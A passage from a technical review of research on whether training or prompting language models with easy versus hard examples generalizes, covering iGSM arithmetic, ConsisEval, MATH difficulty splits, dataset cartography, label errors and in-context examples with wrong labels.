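Here n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss on one example. K measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state. T measures how different the test questions are from the training questions, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The square-root term corresponds to the generalization gap and shrinks as n grows. The last term corresponds to the extrapolation gap and doesn't depend on n.

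The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, not a prediction of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions increase K, reasoning that a harder task probably requires larger changes to the model, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

### Synthetic arithmetic with a known number of steps

In real datasets, hard problems may differ from easy ones in subject, style and quality as well as difficulty. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with iGSM, a program that generates word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. In one problem, a travel backpack holds 7 calculators, a multi-day pack holds 8 times as many, and a rucksack holds 22 hole punchers for every calculator in the two bags. To keep the numbers small, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The multi-day pack therefore holds 10 calculators, because 8 × 7 = 56 becomes 10.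 The two bags hold 17 calculators in total, and the rucksack holds 6 hole punchers, because 22 × 17 = 374 becomes 6.

To familiarise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with these problems, they first trained it on 14,000 of them that had 2 to 8 operations. This model was the baseline. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 5,000 or 10,000 problems with exactly 6, 10 or 14 operations, and tested each copy on 50 problems at each length from 2 to 20 operations. The results are averages over three runs.

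Training on relatively easy problems raised accuracy on easy test problems but lowered it on harder ones, and overall accuracy fell. Training on very hard problems with too little data lowered accuracy on problems of every length, including the short ones the baseline model had already been trained on. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve results on hard problems, while training on easy problems still brought only limited gains.

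In the ten-bin grid, the drop in performance on easy BIG-Bench Hard questions after training on hard ones could have come from the mix of tasks or a bias towards one answer. Neither explanation is likely for iGSM, where all the problems are of the same kind and the answers are numbers. Training on hard problems can apparently damage easier skills when there are too few examples, although the iGSM experiment doesn't show that this happened on BIG-Bench Hard.

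The formal theorem explains this result less well than the informal explanation does. The test has equal numbers of problems at 19 lengths, and each model trained on only one of them. T is therefore 18/19 whether the training problems have 6, 10 or 14 operations, so it can't explain why training on easy problems would extrapolate worse than training on hard ones. The theorem's limit on the loss also rules out almost nothing, because it includes 18/19 of C and the loss can never exceed C. Explaining the difference requires a measure of how much one skill helps with another, but T only measures how often the same problems appear in both the training and test sets.

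The iGSM results also show why an SGR measured with a small training set may not hold for a large one. In an invented example, a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly zero-shot. With 1,000 training examples, it reaches 44% after easy supervision and 45% after hard supervision, so SGR is 80%. With 100,000 examples, it reaches 46% and 60%, and SGR falls to 30% because hard supervision helps much more once there are enough hard labels. Hase and colleagues' SGR values all come from 160 examples or fewer.

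### Hard training and consistency on easy problems

People who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier version of it, but language models sometimes can't. To measure how often this happens, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built ConsisEval, a benchmark of paired questions in mathematics, programming and instruction following. The easy question comes from an existing dataset, such as a three-step problem from GSM8K. GPT-4 drafted harder versions, and human annotators chose and corrected the best one. The hard question has to require everything the easy one does, plus something more. For example, the easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one might ask how many windows there are if each bedroom has two.

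Their consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it has answered the hard one correctly:

consistency score = sum of (P(easy) × P(hard)) / sum of P(hard)

P(easy) and P(hard) are the model's chances of correctly answering the easy and hard questions in a pair, estimated from up to 20 attempts at each, and the sums run over all pairs. Suppose a model has two pairs. In the first, it has a 90% chance on the easy question and 80% on the hard one, and in the second, 50% and 20%. Its score is (0.72 + 0.10) / (0.80 + 0.20), or 82%. The first pair counts four times as much as the second because the model is four times as likely to solve the hard question in it.

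On the mathematics pairs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 87.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 57.9%. A score below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less likely to answer some easy questions correctly than their harder versions, because occasional mistakes also lower the score. For example, a model with a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 50% chance for each hard one would score 90%.

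Yang and colleagues therefore also report a relative score, which adjusts for the model's general ability. It measures where the consistency score falls between a lower bound, the model's average accuracy on easy questions, and an estimated upper bound for a model of similar ability. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo had a consistency score of 88.1%, with bounds of 85.5% and 93.0%, so its relative score was only about 35%.

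Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of 2,500 GSM8K problems with different proportions of easy and hard problems, with difficulty defined by the number of steps. They ran each mixture three times. Both scores generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone.

Two differences may explain why this result doesn't match the grid study and the iGSM experiment, in which hard training sometimes made models worse on easy problems. The generalization gap may have been small here, because even the hard GSM8K problems are grade-school arithmetic, which an 8-billion-weight model can probably learn to solve from 2,500 examples. ConsisEval's easy questions also share most of their story and steps with the hard ones, whereas the easy and hard questions in a grid can be about entirely different things.

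The result supports including hard problems when a developer wants dependable answers to easy ones. It does not show whether easy-to-hard generalization occurs, because a model can become more consistent without solving more hard problems.

### Losses in both directions on competition mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, compared training on easy, hard and combined data. They fine-tuned Llemma-7B, an open mathematics model, on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3, levels 4 and 5, or all five levels. They did this with two sets of solutions, PRM800K (written by a version of GPT-4) and MetaMath (written by ChatGPT), because MATH's own solutions skip steps and are hard for models to imitate. The test was again Math500, which has 262 problems at levels 4 and 5.

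| Training problems | PRM800K, all test problems | PRM800K, hard test problems | MetaMath, all test problems | MetaMath, hard test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 20.6% | 9.9% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Easy only | 19.8% | 12.2% | 30.0% | 14.9% |
| Hard only | 18.4% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 15.3% |

Training on only the easy or only the hard problems gave lower accuracy across all the test problems than training on both. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble generalizing both from easy to hard problems and from hard to easy ones. But the combined training set was about twice as large as either part, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than the range of difficulty. The drops in accuracy are also small, between 4 and 11 problems out of 500.

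The order is reversed on the hard problems alone, where training on everything gave the lowest accuracy and training on easy problems did almost as well as training on hard ones. With PRM800K, the model solved 32 hard problems after easy training and 34 after hard training. With MetaMath, it solved 39 and 40. All these differences, including the lower accuracy after training on everything, are small enough to be due to chance.

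For a developer who cares about hard problems, these figures fit Hase and colleagues' conclusion better than the claim that easy training fails to transfer. But the comparison has no zero-shot score, so we can't tell how much of the 12% or 15% accuracy came from the labels. Sun and colleagues didn't report SGR for their methods because models trained only on easy problems sometimes outperformed those trained on all levels.

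### Training methods that don't imitate a fixed solution

In all the experiments above, the model learned to reproduce reference solutions. The difficulty of the training problems may matter less with other training methods. Liu and colleagues tried dynamic fine-tuning, a variant that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. It was less sensitive to the difficulty of the iGSM training problems and did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the problems were too hard for the amount of data. However, its performance levelled off sooner, and ordinary fine-tuning overtook it once there were enough examples.

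In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions while a teacher model rates every token. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that training this way on either grade-school problems or very hard ones alone gave over 80% of the gain from a varied mixture. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives rewards for correct answers. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) found that adding levels 4 and 5 of MATH to training on levels 1 to 3 lowered accuracy from 21.5% to 18.7% for a model with 0.5 billion weights and from 38.4% to 36.6% for one with 1.5 billion. Accuracy for a model with 3 billion weights went from 46.9% to 47.0%.

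The two methods may differ because their training signals come from different sources. In on-policy distillation, a teacher can give a small model useful feedback on each step of a problem, even if the small model can't finish it. In reinforcement learning, a small model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no reward from it. However, on-policy distillation needs a teacher that is already better at the task, so it is of limited use to a developer who lacks hard labels.

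### From mathematics to knowledge questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a harder problem often requires more of the same operations. A model trained on ten-step problems can learn to keep track of intermediate results, which helps with other ten-step problems. Many science and trivia questions are instead hard because they require a particular fact that the model hasn't learned. Training on 100,000 questions about other facts may not supply the missing one, so the generalization gap could remain large no matter how many hard examples the model is trained on.

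Sorting questions by the length of their reasoning can also misclassify knowledge questions. For example, the Humanity's Last Exam question about the tendons near a hummingbird's tail requires expert knowledge of anatomy but little reasoning, so this method could count it as easy.

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the pattern extends beyond mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on OpenScience, varying the difficulty and amount of training data as before, and averaged the model's accuracy on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Again, the best difficulty was intermediate and rose with the size of the training set. They found the same with Llama 3.2 3B on OpenMath, so the pattern isn't limited to one family of models.

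The science result comes from one small model specialised for mathematics, and the training examples all contain written reasoning. It supports applying the two-gap explanation to science questions that take several steps to work out, such as physics or chemistry calculations. It is weak evidence about questions that mainly test recall, and none of these studies trained models on trivia.

On this evidence, a developer with a few hundred labels for science questions has little reason to insist on hard questions. With tens of thousands of labels for questions that need long calculations, labels for hard questions are probably more useful, and collecting more easy ones is unlikely to match their benefit. If the model is missing facts, it needs training text that contains them, whatever the difficulty of the questions.

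## Training examples mapped by how a model learns them

The difficulty measures described so far rate a question by its content, by people's judgements or by other models' answers. Dataset cartography instead sorts training examples by how well the model does on each one during its own training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for encoder models, which classify text but don't generate it. Developers then typically added an untrained output layer to a pretrained encoder and fine-tuned the whole network for a single task. With this kind of model, training on only the easiest examples worked less well than training on a random sample, and training on the examples where the model's predictions varied most worked best.

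### Drawing the map

Training usually goes through the data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After every epoch, the experimenter records the probability p that the model gives to the correct label of each training example. After E epochs, each example has E probabilities. Their mean is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

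variability = √(((p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²) / E)

Here are three invented examples over five epochs.

| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.28 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

A data map plots every example as a point, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Easy examples are at the top left and hard-to-learn ones at the bottom left. Ambiguous examples are on the right, around the middle of the confidence scale, because a probability that varies widely can't average close to 0 or 1. The regions have no fixed borders. In all four datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, most examples were easy to learn.

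"Ambiguous" describes the model's record on an example, not the wording of the question. The standard deviation ignores the order of the probabilities, so an example the model learns late but steadily can also count as ambiguous. For instance, probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 give a confidence of 0.56 and a variability of 0.32, which is higher than the variability of the fluctuating example in the table.

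The map also depends on the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that maps from different models had a similar overall shape, but the same example could fall in different regions. When they repeated training from different random starting points, the measures had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs.

### Training on one region at a time

To find out which examples were most useful, the researchers trained new copies of RoBERTa-large, an encoder released in 2019, on a third of each dataset. This third contained either the examples with the highest confidence, those with the lowest confidence (hard to learn), those with the highest variability (ambiguous), or a random sample. They tested each copy on questions from the same dataset (in distribution) and on questions that other people had collected separately or written to be misleading (out of distribution).

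The table covers three of the four datasets. WinoGrande is a common-sense test also included in Easy2Hard-Bench, and its outside test is the older Winograd Schema Challenge. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and its outside test is a set of handwritten diagnostic questions. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and its outside test adds distracting sentences. The SNLI figures are the best of three runs, and the others are averages of three.

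| Training data | WinoGrande | Outside test | SNLI | Outside test | QNLI | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% | 91.3% | 60.4% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 62.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

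On all three outside tests, training on the ambiguous third gave higher scores than training on the full dataset. The difference is most convincing on QNLI, where it is about 117 of 5,324 questions. On WinoGrande it is only about seven of 424. Results were similar on MultiNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but uses text from a wider range of genres.

The evidence against training on easy examples is more limited, because the researchers reported results for the highest-confidence third only on WinoGrande. The model trained on that third scored about four points below the one trained on a random third on the in-distribution test, and less than two points below it on the outside test. WinoGrande may also be a poor dataset for testing the value of easy examples. Its makers had filtered the official test questions to remove those that simple classifiers could predict, which according to Swayamdipta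 and colleagues made the in-distribution test harder than the outside one.

The good results for the hard-to-learn third don't show that examples the model almost never gets right are good training data. WinoGrande has few such examples, so the hard-to-learn third, which has the lowest confidence, must also include many examples with middling confidence. Many of these are probably also in the ambiguous third.

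### How many easy examples training needs

Ambiguous examples worked well only in large numbers. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the most ambiguous 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WinoGrande. Accuracy was high on both tests with 25% or more of the data, but no better than chance with 17% or less, even after several restarts. Random samples of the same sizes worked less well as they got smaller, but failed only at 1%, or about 400 examples.

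The researchers then took the 17% set, about 6,900 examples, and replaced some of the ambiguous examples with easy ones. Replacing a tenth of the set was enough for training to succeed, and in-distribution accuracy rose above that of a random sample of the same size. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again. On the out-of-distribution test, the mixtures did no better than the random sample, so at this size ambiguous examples no longer had an advantage on unfamiliar questions.

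The paper doesn't establish why small ambiguous sets fail. It notes that large models often fail to train on small datasets, but random samples of the same size worked, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. Easy examples may give the untrained output layer a consistent signal about what the task is, while ambiguous examples give it conflicting signals. A large language model that can already answer the questions would need this consistent signal less.

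### Wrong and disputed labels

An example can have low confidence because the question is hard or because its label is wrong. In one WinoGrande example, Amy's handwriting is careful and Cynthia's is sloppy, and the model must choose who was careless. The dataset labels Amy as the answer, though it should be Cynthia. A model that has learned the task will keep giving Amy a low probability, which puts the example in the hard-to-learn region.

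Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by flipping 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retraining the model. They flipped the labels of easy examples, since those were unlikely to be mislabelled already. After retraining, the flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score separated them perfectly from untouched examples on a small balanced test. This was easier than finding natural errors, because every flipped example had originally been easy for the model.

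On the original data, the classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of more than 500,000 SNLI examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels or the classifier's output. On SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others. On WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%. The 67% figure is less certain because the paper describes a sample of 50, although the classifier flagged only 31 examples.

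Removing the flagged examples from WinoGrande made little difference to accuracy, as expected given how few there were. Filtering might help more on a dataset with more errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* could provide such a test, but its flagged examples have not yet been checked by hand.

That 2026 paper proposes combining cartography with a method based on predictions for held-out examples. The reasoning is that an example both methods flag is very likely a real error.

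A label can also be disputed without being wrong. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) used SNLI and MultiNLI examples each labelled by 100 people. Steele fine-tuned four encoders and two small language models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion weights) using LoRA. Like QLoRA, LoRA trains small added matrices, but it doesn't compress the original model. During training, loss generally fell on the examples people agreed about, but in all six models it rose on those they disagreed about most. Full fine-tuning, which Steele tried only on the encoders, reduced the loss on both kinds.

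Unreliable majority labels could have caused the rise, so Steele also trained a model on the full distribution of the 100 answers instead of only the most common one. The loss on disputed examples rose by almost the same amount. His preferred explanation is that the small matrices can't fit the agreed and disputed examples at once. Disagreement is still only a small part of what makes an example hard to learn. Its correlation with average loss over training, which is nearly interchangeable with cartography's confidence, was at most 0.43, so it accounts for at most about 18% of the variation in that loss.

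### Related measures

In 2018, Toneva and colleagues proposed counting forgetting events, which occur when a model gets a training example right and later gets it wrong. With two answer options, the fluctuating example in the first table has two such events, when the probability of its correct answer drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and from 0.9 to 0.3. The example that the model learned late but steadily has none, although its variability is higher. In Swayamdipta and colleagues' comparison on WinoGrande, a model trained on a third of the data chosen by forgetting events scored 75.5% in distribution, better than one trained on a random third but worse than one trained on the ambiguous third. On the outside test it scored 84.8%, slightly below the model trained on the random third.

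Pointwise V-information, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how much the question helps a particular kind of model predict the answer. It compares two fine-tuned copies of the model. One sees the questions, and the other sees a blank input and can learn only how common each label is:

pointwise V-information = log₂(probability of the correct label with the question / probability without it)

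Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the copy without questions gives each a probability of 0.5. If the copy that sees the questions gives the correct answer 0.9, the question is worth log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If it gives the correct answer only 0.1, the value is −2.3 bits, which indicates a hard question or a wrong label. If 90% of the answers were "yes", a probability of 0.9 for a correct "yes" would be worth 0 bits, because the copy without questions would also give "yes" 0.9. Cartography doesn't correct for how common a label is, so examples with a common label can look easy just because the model has learned to favour that label.

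Kordi and colleagues object that cartography and V-information both require a lot of computation and describe difficulty for only one model or type of model. They therefore used item response theory with thousands of models. But a developer who wants to improve one particular model may need a measure of difficulty specific to that model.

Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, studied which training examples to discard, mainly with image classifiers. They found it better to keep the hard examples when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce. The WinoGrande results partly fit this, since sets of 10,000 or more ambiguous examples worked well and smaller sets failed. Liu and colleagues also found that the optimal difficulty for language models rose with the amount of data.

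### Cartography with large language models

A language model's answer can have many tokens, so there is no single label probability to map. In *Hidden Cartographer*, Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the correct answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the result is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. The averaging keeps long answers from looking hard just because they have more tokens. Confidence and variability are then the mean and standard deviation of this value over several saved versions of the model, as before.

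The researchers rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and score each example as follows:

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.5 × variability − 0.2 × (distance of confidence from its median + distance of variability from its median)

The score always rises with confidence, but more slowly above the median, so the easier of two equally variable examples scores higher. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, the ambiguous third was chosen by variability alone and the hard-to-learn third by low confidence. Qin and colleagues want examples that the model can learn but hasn't mastered, and they treat very low confidence as a possible sign of noise.

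One study fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on medical, legal and financial questions. It obtained labels for 20% or 30% of each pool and trained the model on half of the labeled questions.

| Training data | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 32.5% | 36.8% |
| Everything | 53.1% | 34.2% | 58.6% |
| Random 10% or 15% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| Selected 10% or 15% | 51.5% | 44.7% | 77.9% |

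The gain over random selection was about three points in medicine and finance. The nine-point gain in law came almost entirely from one task, classifying legal cases, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to 66.8%. Accuracy on legal exam questions rose by less than three points. In finance, training on all the examples was 16 points worse than training on a random 15% of them, so something besides example difficulty, perhaps the mix of tasks, had a large effect.

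A further test on the medical questions shows more clearly what cartography itself contributed. The researchers labelled a random 30% of the pool, mapped it and trained on the best-scoring half. Average accuracy was 51.0%, half a point below the full method and 2.4 points above random selection. This is reasonable evidence that the map helps choose among already labelled examples. The experiment doesn't test easy-to-hard generalization, because it didn't reserve the hard questions for testing.

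Cartography can't place an example on the map without knowing the correct answer, which is a drawback for anyone trying to save on labelling. Qin and colleagues partly get around this by predicting an example's position from the model's internal activations on the question alone. With 5% of the pool labelled, their predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with actual confidence and between 0.55 and 0.68 with actual variability. A developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to have specialists answer.

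Newer work doesn't consistently favour variable examples. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) adapts the idea to preference data, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. Its hypothesis is that responses of consistently high quality make the best training data. Even encoders don't always learn best from ambiguous examples. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) trained RoBERTa-large on thirds of several human-written datasets. For rating the sentiment of film reviews, the highest-confidence third gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for a random third and 51.6% for the most variable one. The hardest examples gave 30% to 33%. For analysing the grammar of sentences, the most variable third did better, with 92.6% compared with 87.5% for the highest-confidence third.

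### Why easy training looked worse in 2020

The results contrast with Hase and colleagues' partly because of the baseline. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on a random sample and on the full dataset, not with a model that had no labels. An encoder with an untrained output layer can only guess, so its zero-shot accuracy on WinoGrande's two-option questions would be about 50%. Training on the highest-confidence third raised accuracy 19.4 points above that level, and training on the hard-to-learn third raised it 27.9 points. The gain from easy examples was therefore about 70% of the gain from hard ones, and about 91% on the outside test. These ratios aren't true SGR values, because the test questions weren't all hard, but they fall in the range that Hase and colleagues presented as a success for easy labels.

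Another difference is that RoBERTa had to learn the task itself from thousands of labels, whereas Llama 2 70B could already answer many of the questions and saw at most 160 examples. If the labels mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, easy questions can teach this as well as hard ones, but a model that has to learn the distinctions that decide difficult cases needs examples that contain them.

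The two groups also had different goals. Swayamdipta and colleagues already had labels for the whole dataset and wanted to know which part was most useful to train on, especially for answering questions from other sources. Easy examples may prepare a model particularly poorly for those questions. In SNLI, for instance, a word such as "nobody" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction. A model can get such examples right by relying on the word, then fail on a test where the shortcut doesn't work. Hase and colleagues mostly tested on harder questions from the same dataset, where a shortcut is more likely to remain useful.

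Finally, the easy examples were those on which the model being trained was most confident. In standard classification training, an example's push towards its correct label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. At p = 0.96 this is 0.04, and at p = 0.09 it is 0.91, more than 20 times as large. The examples with the highest confidence therefore soon stop changing the model. A third-grade science question that is easy for people, such as the one about the rolling ball, can still teach a model something. This may also be why SGR on ARC was lower when difficulty was based on the failures of smaller models rather than on people's judgements.

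## Easy, hard and wrong examples in the prompt

Training on an example that a model already answers confidently barely changes the model's weights, but the same example in a prompt can still show it how to answer. In 2022, researchers found that harder prompt examples worked better on problems with written reasoning. Two years later, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples worked nearly as well as hard ones. These results differ less than they seem to, because the researchers measured the benefit against different baselines. Other experiments tested prompts with wrong answers, which is relevant to choosing between easy questions with reliable answers and hard questions with doubtful ones.

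### Examples with more reasoning steps

In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) filled a prompt with the eight GSM8K training problems whose worked solutions had the most steps. These averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 2.8 for eight random training problems and 3.4 for eight examples that other researchers had written by hand. They tested text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, two OpenAI models that are now many generations old.

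| Dataset | Model | Hand-written examples | Random or simple examples | Complex examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | 48.1% | 49.7% | 55.4% |
| GSM8K | code-davinci-002 | 61.0% | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| MathQA | text-davinci-002 | 30.1% | 34.8% | 36.0% |
| MathQA | code-davinci-002 | 29.3% | 40.5% | 47.3% |
| StrategyQA | text-davinci-002 | 66.9% | 71.1% | 77.0% |
| StrategyQA | code-davinci-002 | 73.1% | 74.4% | 73.9% |

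The middle column shows random examples for the two mathematics datasets and simple ones for StrategyQA. Fu and colleagues report their largest gain, 18 points on MathQA, over hand-written examples, none of which came from MathQA. The gain over random MathQA problems is 6.8 points. For StrategyQA, Fu and colleagues chose the longest questions as complex examples and wrote the reasoning themselves. Complex examples scored six points higher than simple ones with one model and half a point lower with the other, so the evidence for hard examples on trivia is mixed.

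The paper is inconsistent about which test questions complex examples helped. According to the main text, they helped most on problems with few steps and made little difference on hard ones. But according to a figure caption, simple examples did better on GSM8K problems of up to three steps, and complex examples did better on longer ones. The caption is consistent with the later results of Hase and colleagues, in which hard GSM8K examples raised accuracy on hard problems and lowered it on easy ones.

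### Length of the reasoning or difficulty of the question

A nine-step example has a harder question and more solution steps than a three-step one, and it makes the whole prompt longer. Fu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of some of these differences on 200 GSM8K problems.

| Prompt | Steps per example | Characters per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 simple examples | 3 | Not stated | 51% |
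| 8 complex examples with short steps | 9 | 36 | 51% |
| 8 examples chosen for total length | About 7 | 112 | 57% |
| 8 complex examples | 9 | 74 | 58.5% |

They conclude that the number of steps per example matters most, provided the steps are of moderate length. The first and last rows support this, since both prompts contain 72 steps in total. But the nine-step examples with short steps did no better than the three-step examples, so explaining each step fully may matter as much as having many steps. The 7.5-point gap is only 15 problems.

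None of these comparisons shows whether a hard question helps in itself. That would require giving the same question a short solution in one prompt and a long one in another. When examples were chosen by question length in a further test, accuracy rose from 49% with the shortest questions to 52.5% with the longest. Choosing by the number of reasoning steps made a larger difference, from 43% to 58.5%. This hints that the length of the reasoning matters more than the question, although question length is a poor measure of difficulty.

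The 2024 results fit this explanation. Hard examples had an advantage on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where Hase and colleagues included written reasoning, but almost none on ARC and MMLU, where they didn't. These datasets also differ in subject and in how they define "hard", so the pattern is only suggestive.

### The choice of baseline

Fu and colleagues compared one set of examples with another, whereas SGR compares examples with no examples. Results from a second group let us estimate Fu and colleagues' gain over using no examples. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) found that code-davinci-002 solved 16.4% of GSM8K problems zero-shot and 60.9% with one two-step worked example. With Fu and colleagues' eight complex examples, the same model solved 66.6%.

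The easy example therefore gave 44.5 of the 50.2 points that the complex examples gave, or 89%. This isn't a true SGR, because the two groups used different prompts and different numbers of examples, and the test included easy problems. But it shows how both conclusions can be right, since one easy example gave most of the benefit and complex examples solved another 5.7% of the problems, which is a useful gain.

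Most of that benefit came from showing the model written reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues used examples that gave answers without reasoning, accuracy was 17.1%, less than one percentage point above zero-shot.

### Splitting a hard problem into easy ones

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting to help models solve problems longer than the examples in the prompt. The model first lists simpler subproblems, then solves them in order, with each answer available when it solves the next.

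The GSM8K example asks how many apples two girls have together if one has five and the other has two more than that. An ordinary chain-of-thought solution calculates that the second girl has seven, then adds the two numbers. The least-to-most version first lists two questions (how many does the second girl have, and how many do they have together?), then answers each. The table shows the accuracy of code-davinci-002 with one such example in the prompt.

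| Steps in the test problem | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| All | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Adding a list of subproblems to an easy example helped more with long problems than with short ones. The overall gain was small, but the gain on the hardest problems was six points.

The gains were far larger on artificial tasks. In one, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The prompt's examples were lists of two and three words. On lists of twelve words, accuracy was 31.8% with chain of thought and 74.0% with least-to-most prompting. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples raised its accuracy only to 38.4%. On SCAN, a test of compositional generalization with commands such as "look thrice after jump", least-to-most prompting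 raised accuracy on commands with longer action sequences from 16.2% to 99.7%.

These tasks are easy to split into simple steps. To process a twelve-word list, the model takes its answer for the first eleven words and adds one letter, which is no harder than the step in the example. The model therefore never has to solve anything much harder than what it has seen.

Splitting a GSM8K problem into simpler ones can be hard for a model. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person split up the problems the model had failed, it could solve almost all of them. They also warn that an example of splitting a mathematics problem doesn't teach a model to split a StrategyQA question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A developer would need new examples for each kind of question, and even a perfect split can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

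### Random labels

If examples mainly show a model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it, the answers might not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on 26 datasets, including sentiment analysis, science questions and common-sense questions. Their models had between 774 million and 175 billion weights, and each prompt normally had 16 examples. They compared examples that had correct labels with examples whose labels they chose at random from the possible answers.

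Random labels lowered performance by at most about five points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. With labels that were always wrong, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J still kept 97% of its improvement over zero-shot on four multiple-choice datasets, including ARC. On classification tasks, it lost nearly ten points but still did better than with no examples.

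Changing the questions often lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the questions in the examples with unrelated sentences, several models lost between 3 and 16 points. GPT-J did worse on multiple-choice questions with these examples than with none. This makes it less surprising that easy science questions can stand in for hard ones, since they still show the model the right subject and form of answer. But format alone is not enough, because Hase and colleagues got different results from trivially simple examples in the same format.

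### When the labels do matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenges the general conclusion because averaging over many datasets hides large differences between them. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. A drop of 80 points means that accuracy with the wrong labels was at most 20%, so the model was probably following them.

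The paper measures the effect of label errors by fitting a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changes. The slope, called sensitivity, is how many points accuracy falls for each percentage point of labels made wrong. Across 17 classification datasets, it averaged about 0.31 in the paper's own set-up, so making 20% of the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about six points. On individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

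A second measure compares the harm from random labels with the total benefit of correct ones:

label effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 56% with random labels and 60% with correct labels. The ratio is (60 − 56)/(60 − 50), or 40%, so random labels provide the other 60% of the gain over zero-shot. That 60% is calculated the same way as SGR, with random labels in place of easy ones. The paper limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, so when random labels push accuracy below zero-shot, the ratio doesn't show by how much.

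The datasets with sensitivity below 0.1 tended to be ones where the models could barely do the task. So when wrong labels make no difference on hard questions, the model may already know how to answer, or it may be learning nothing from the examples. Only a comparison with zero-shot accuracy can distinguish the two.

### What label errors cost on hard questions

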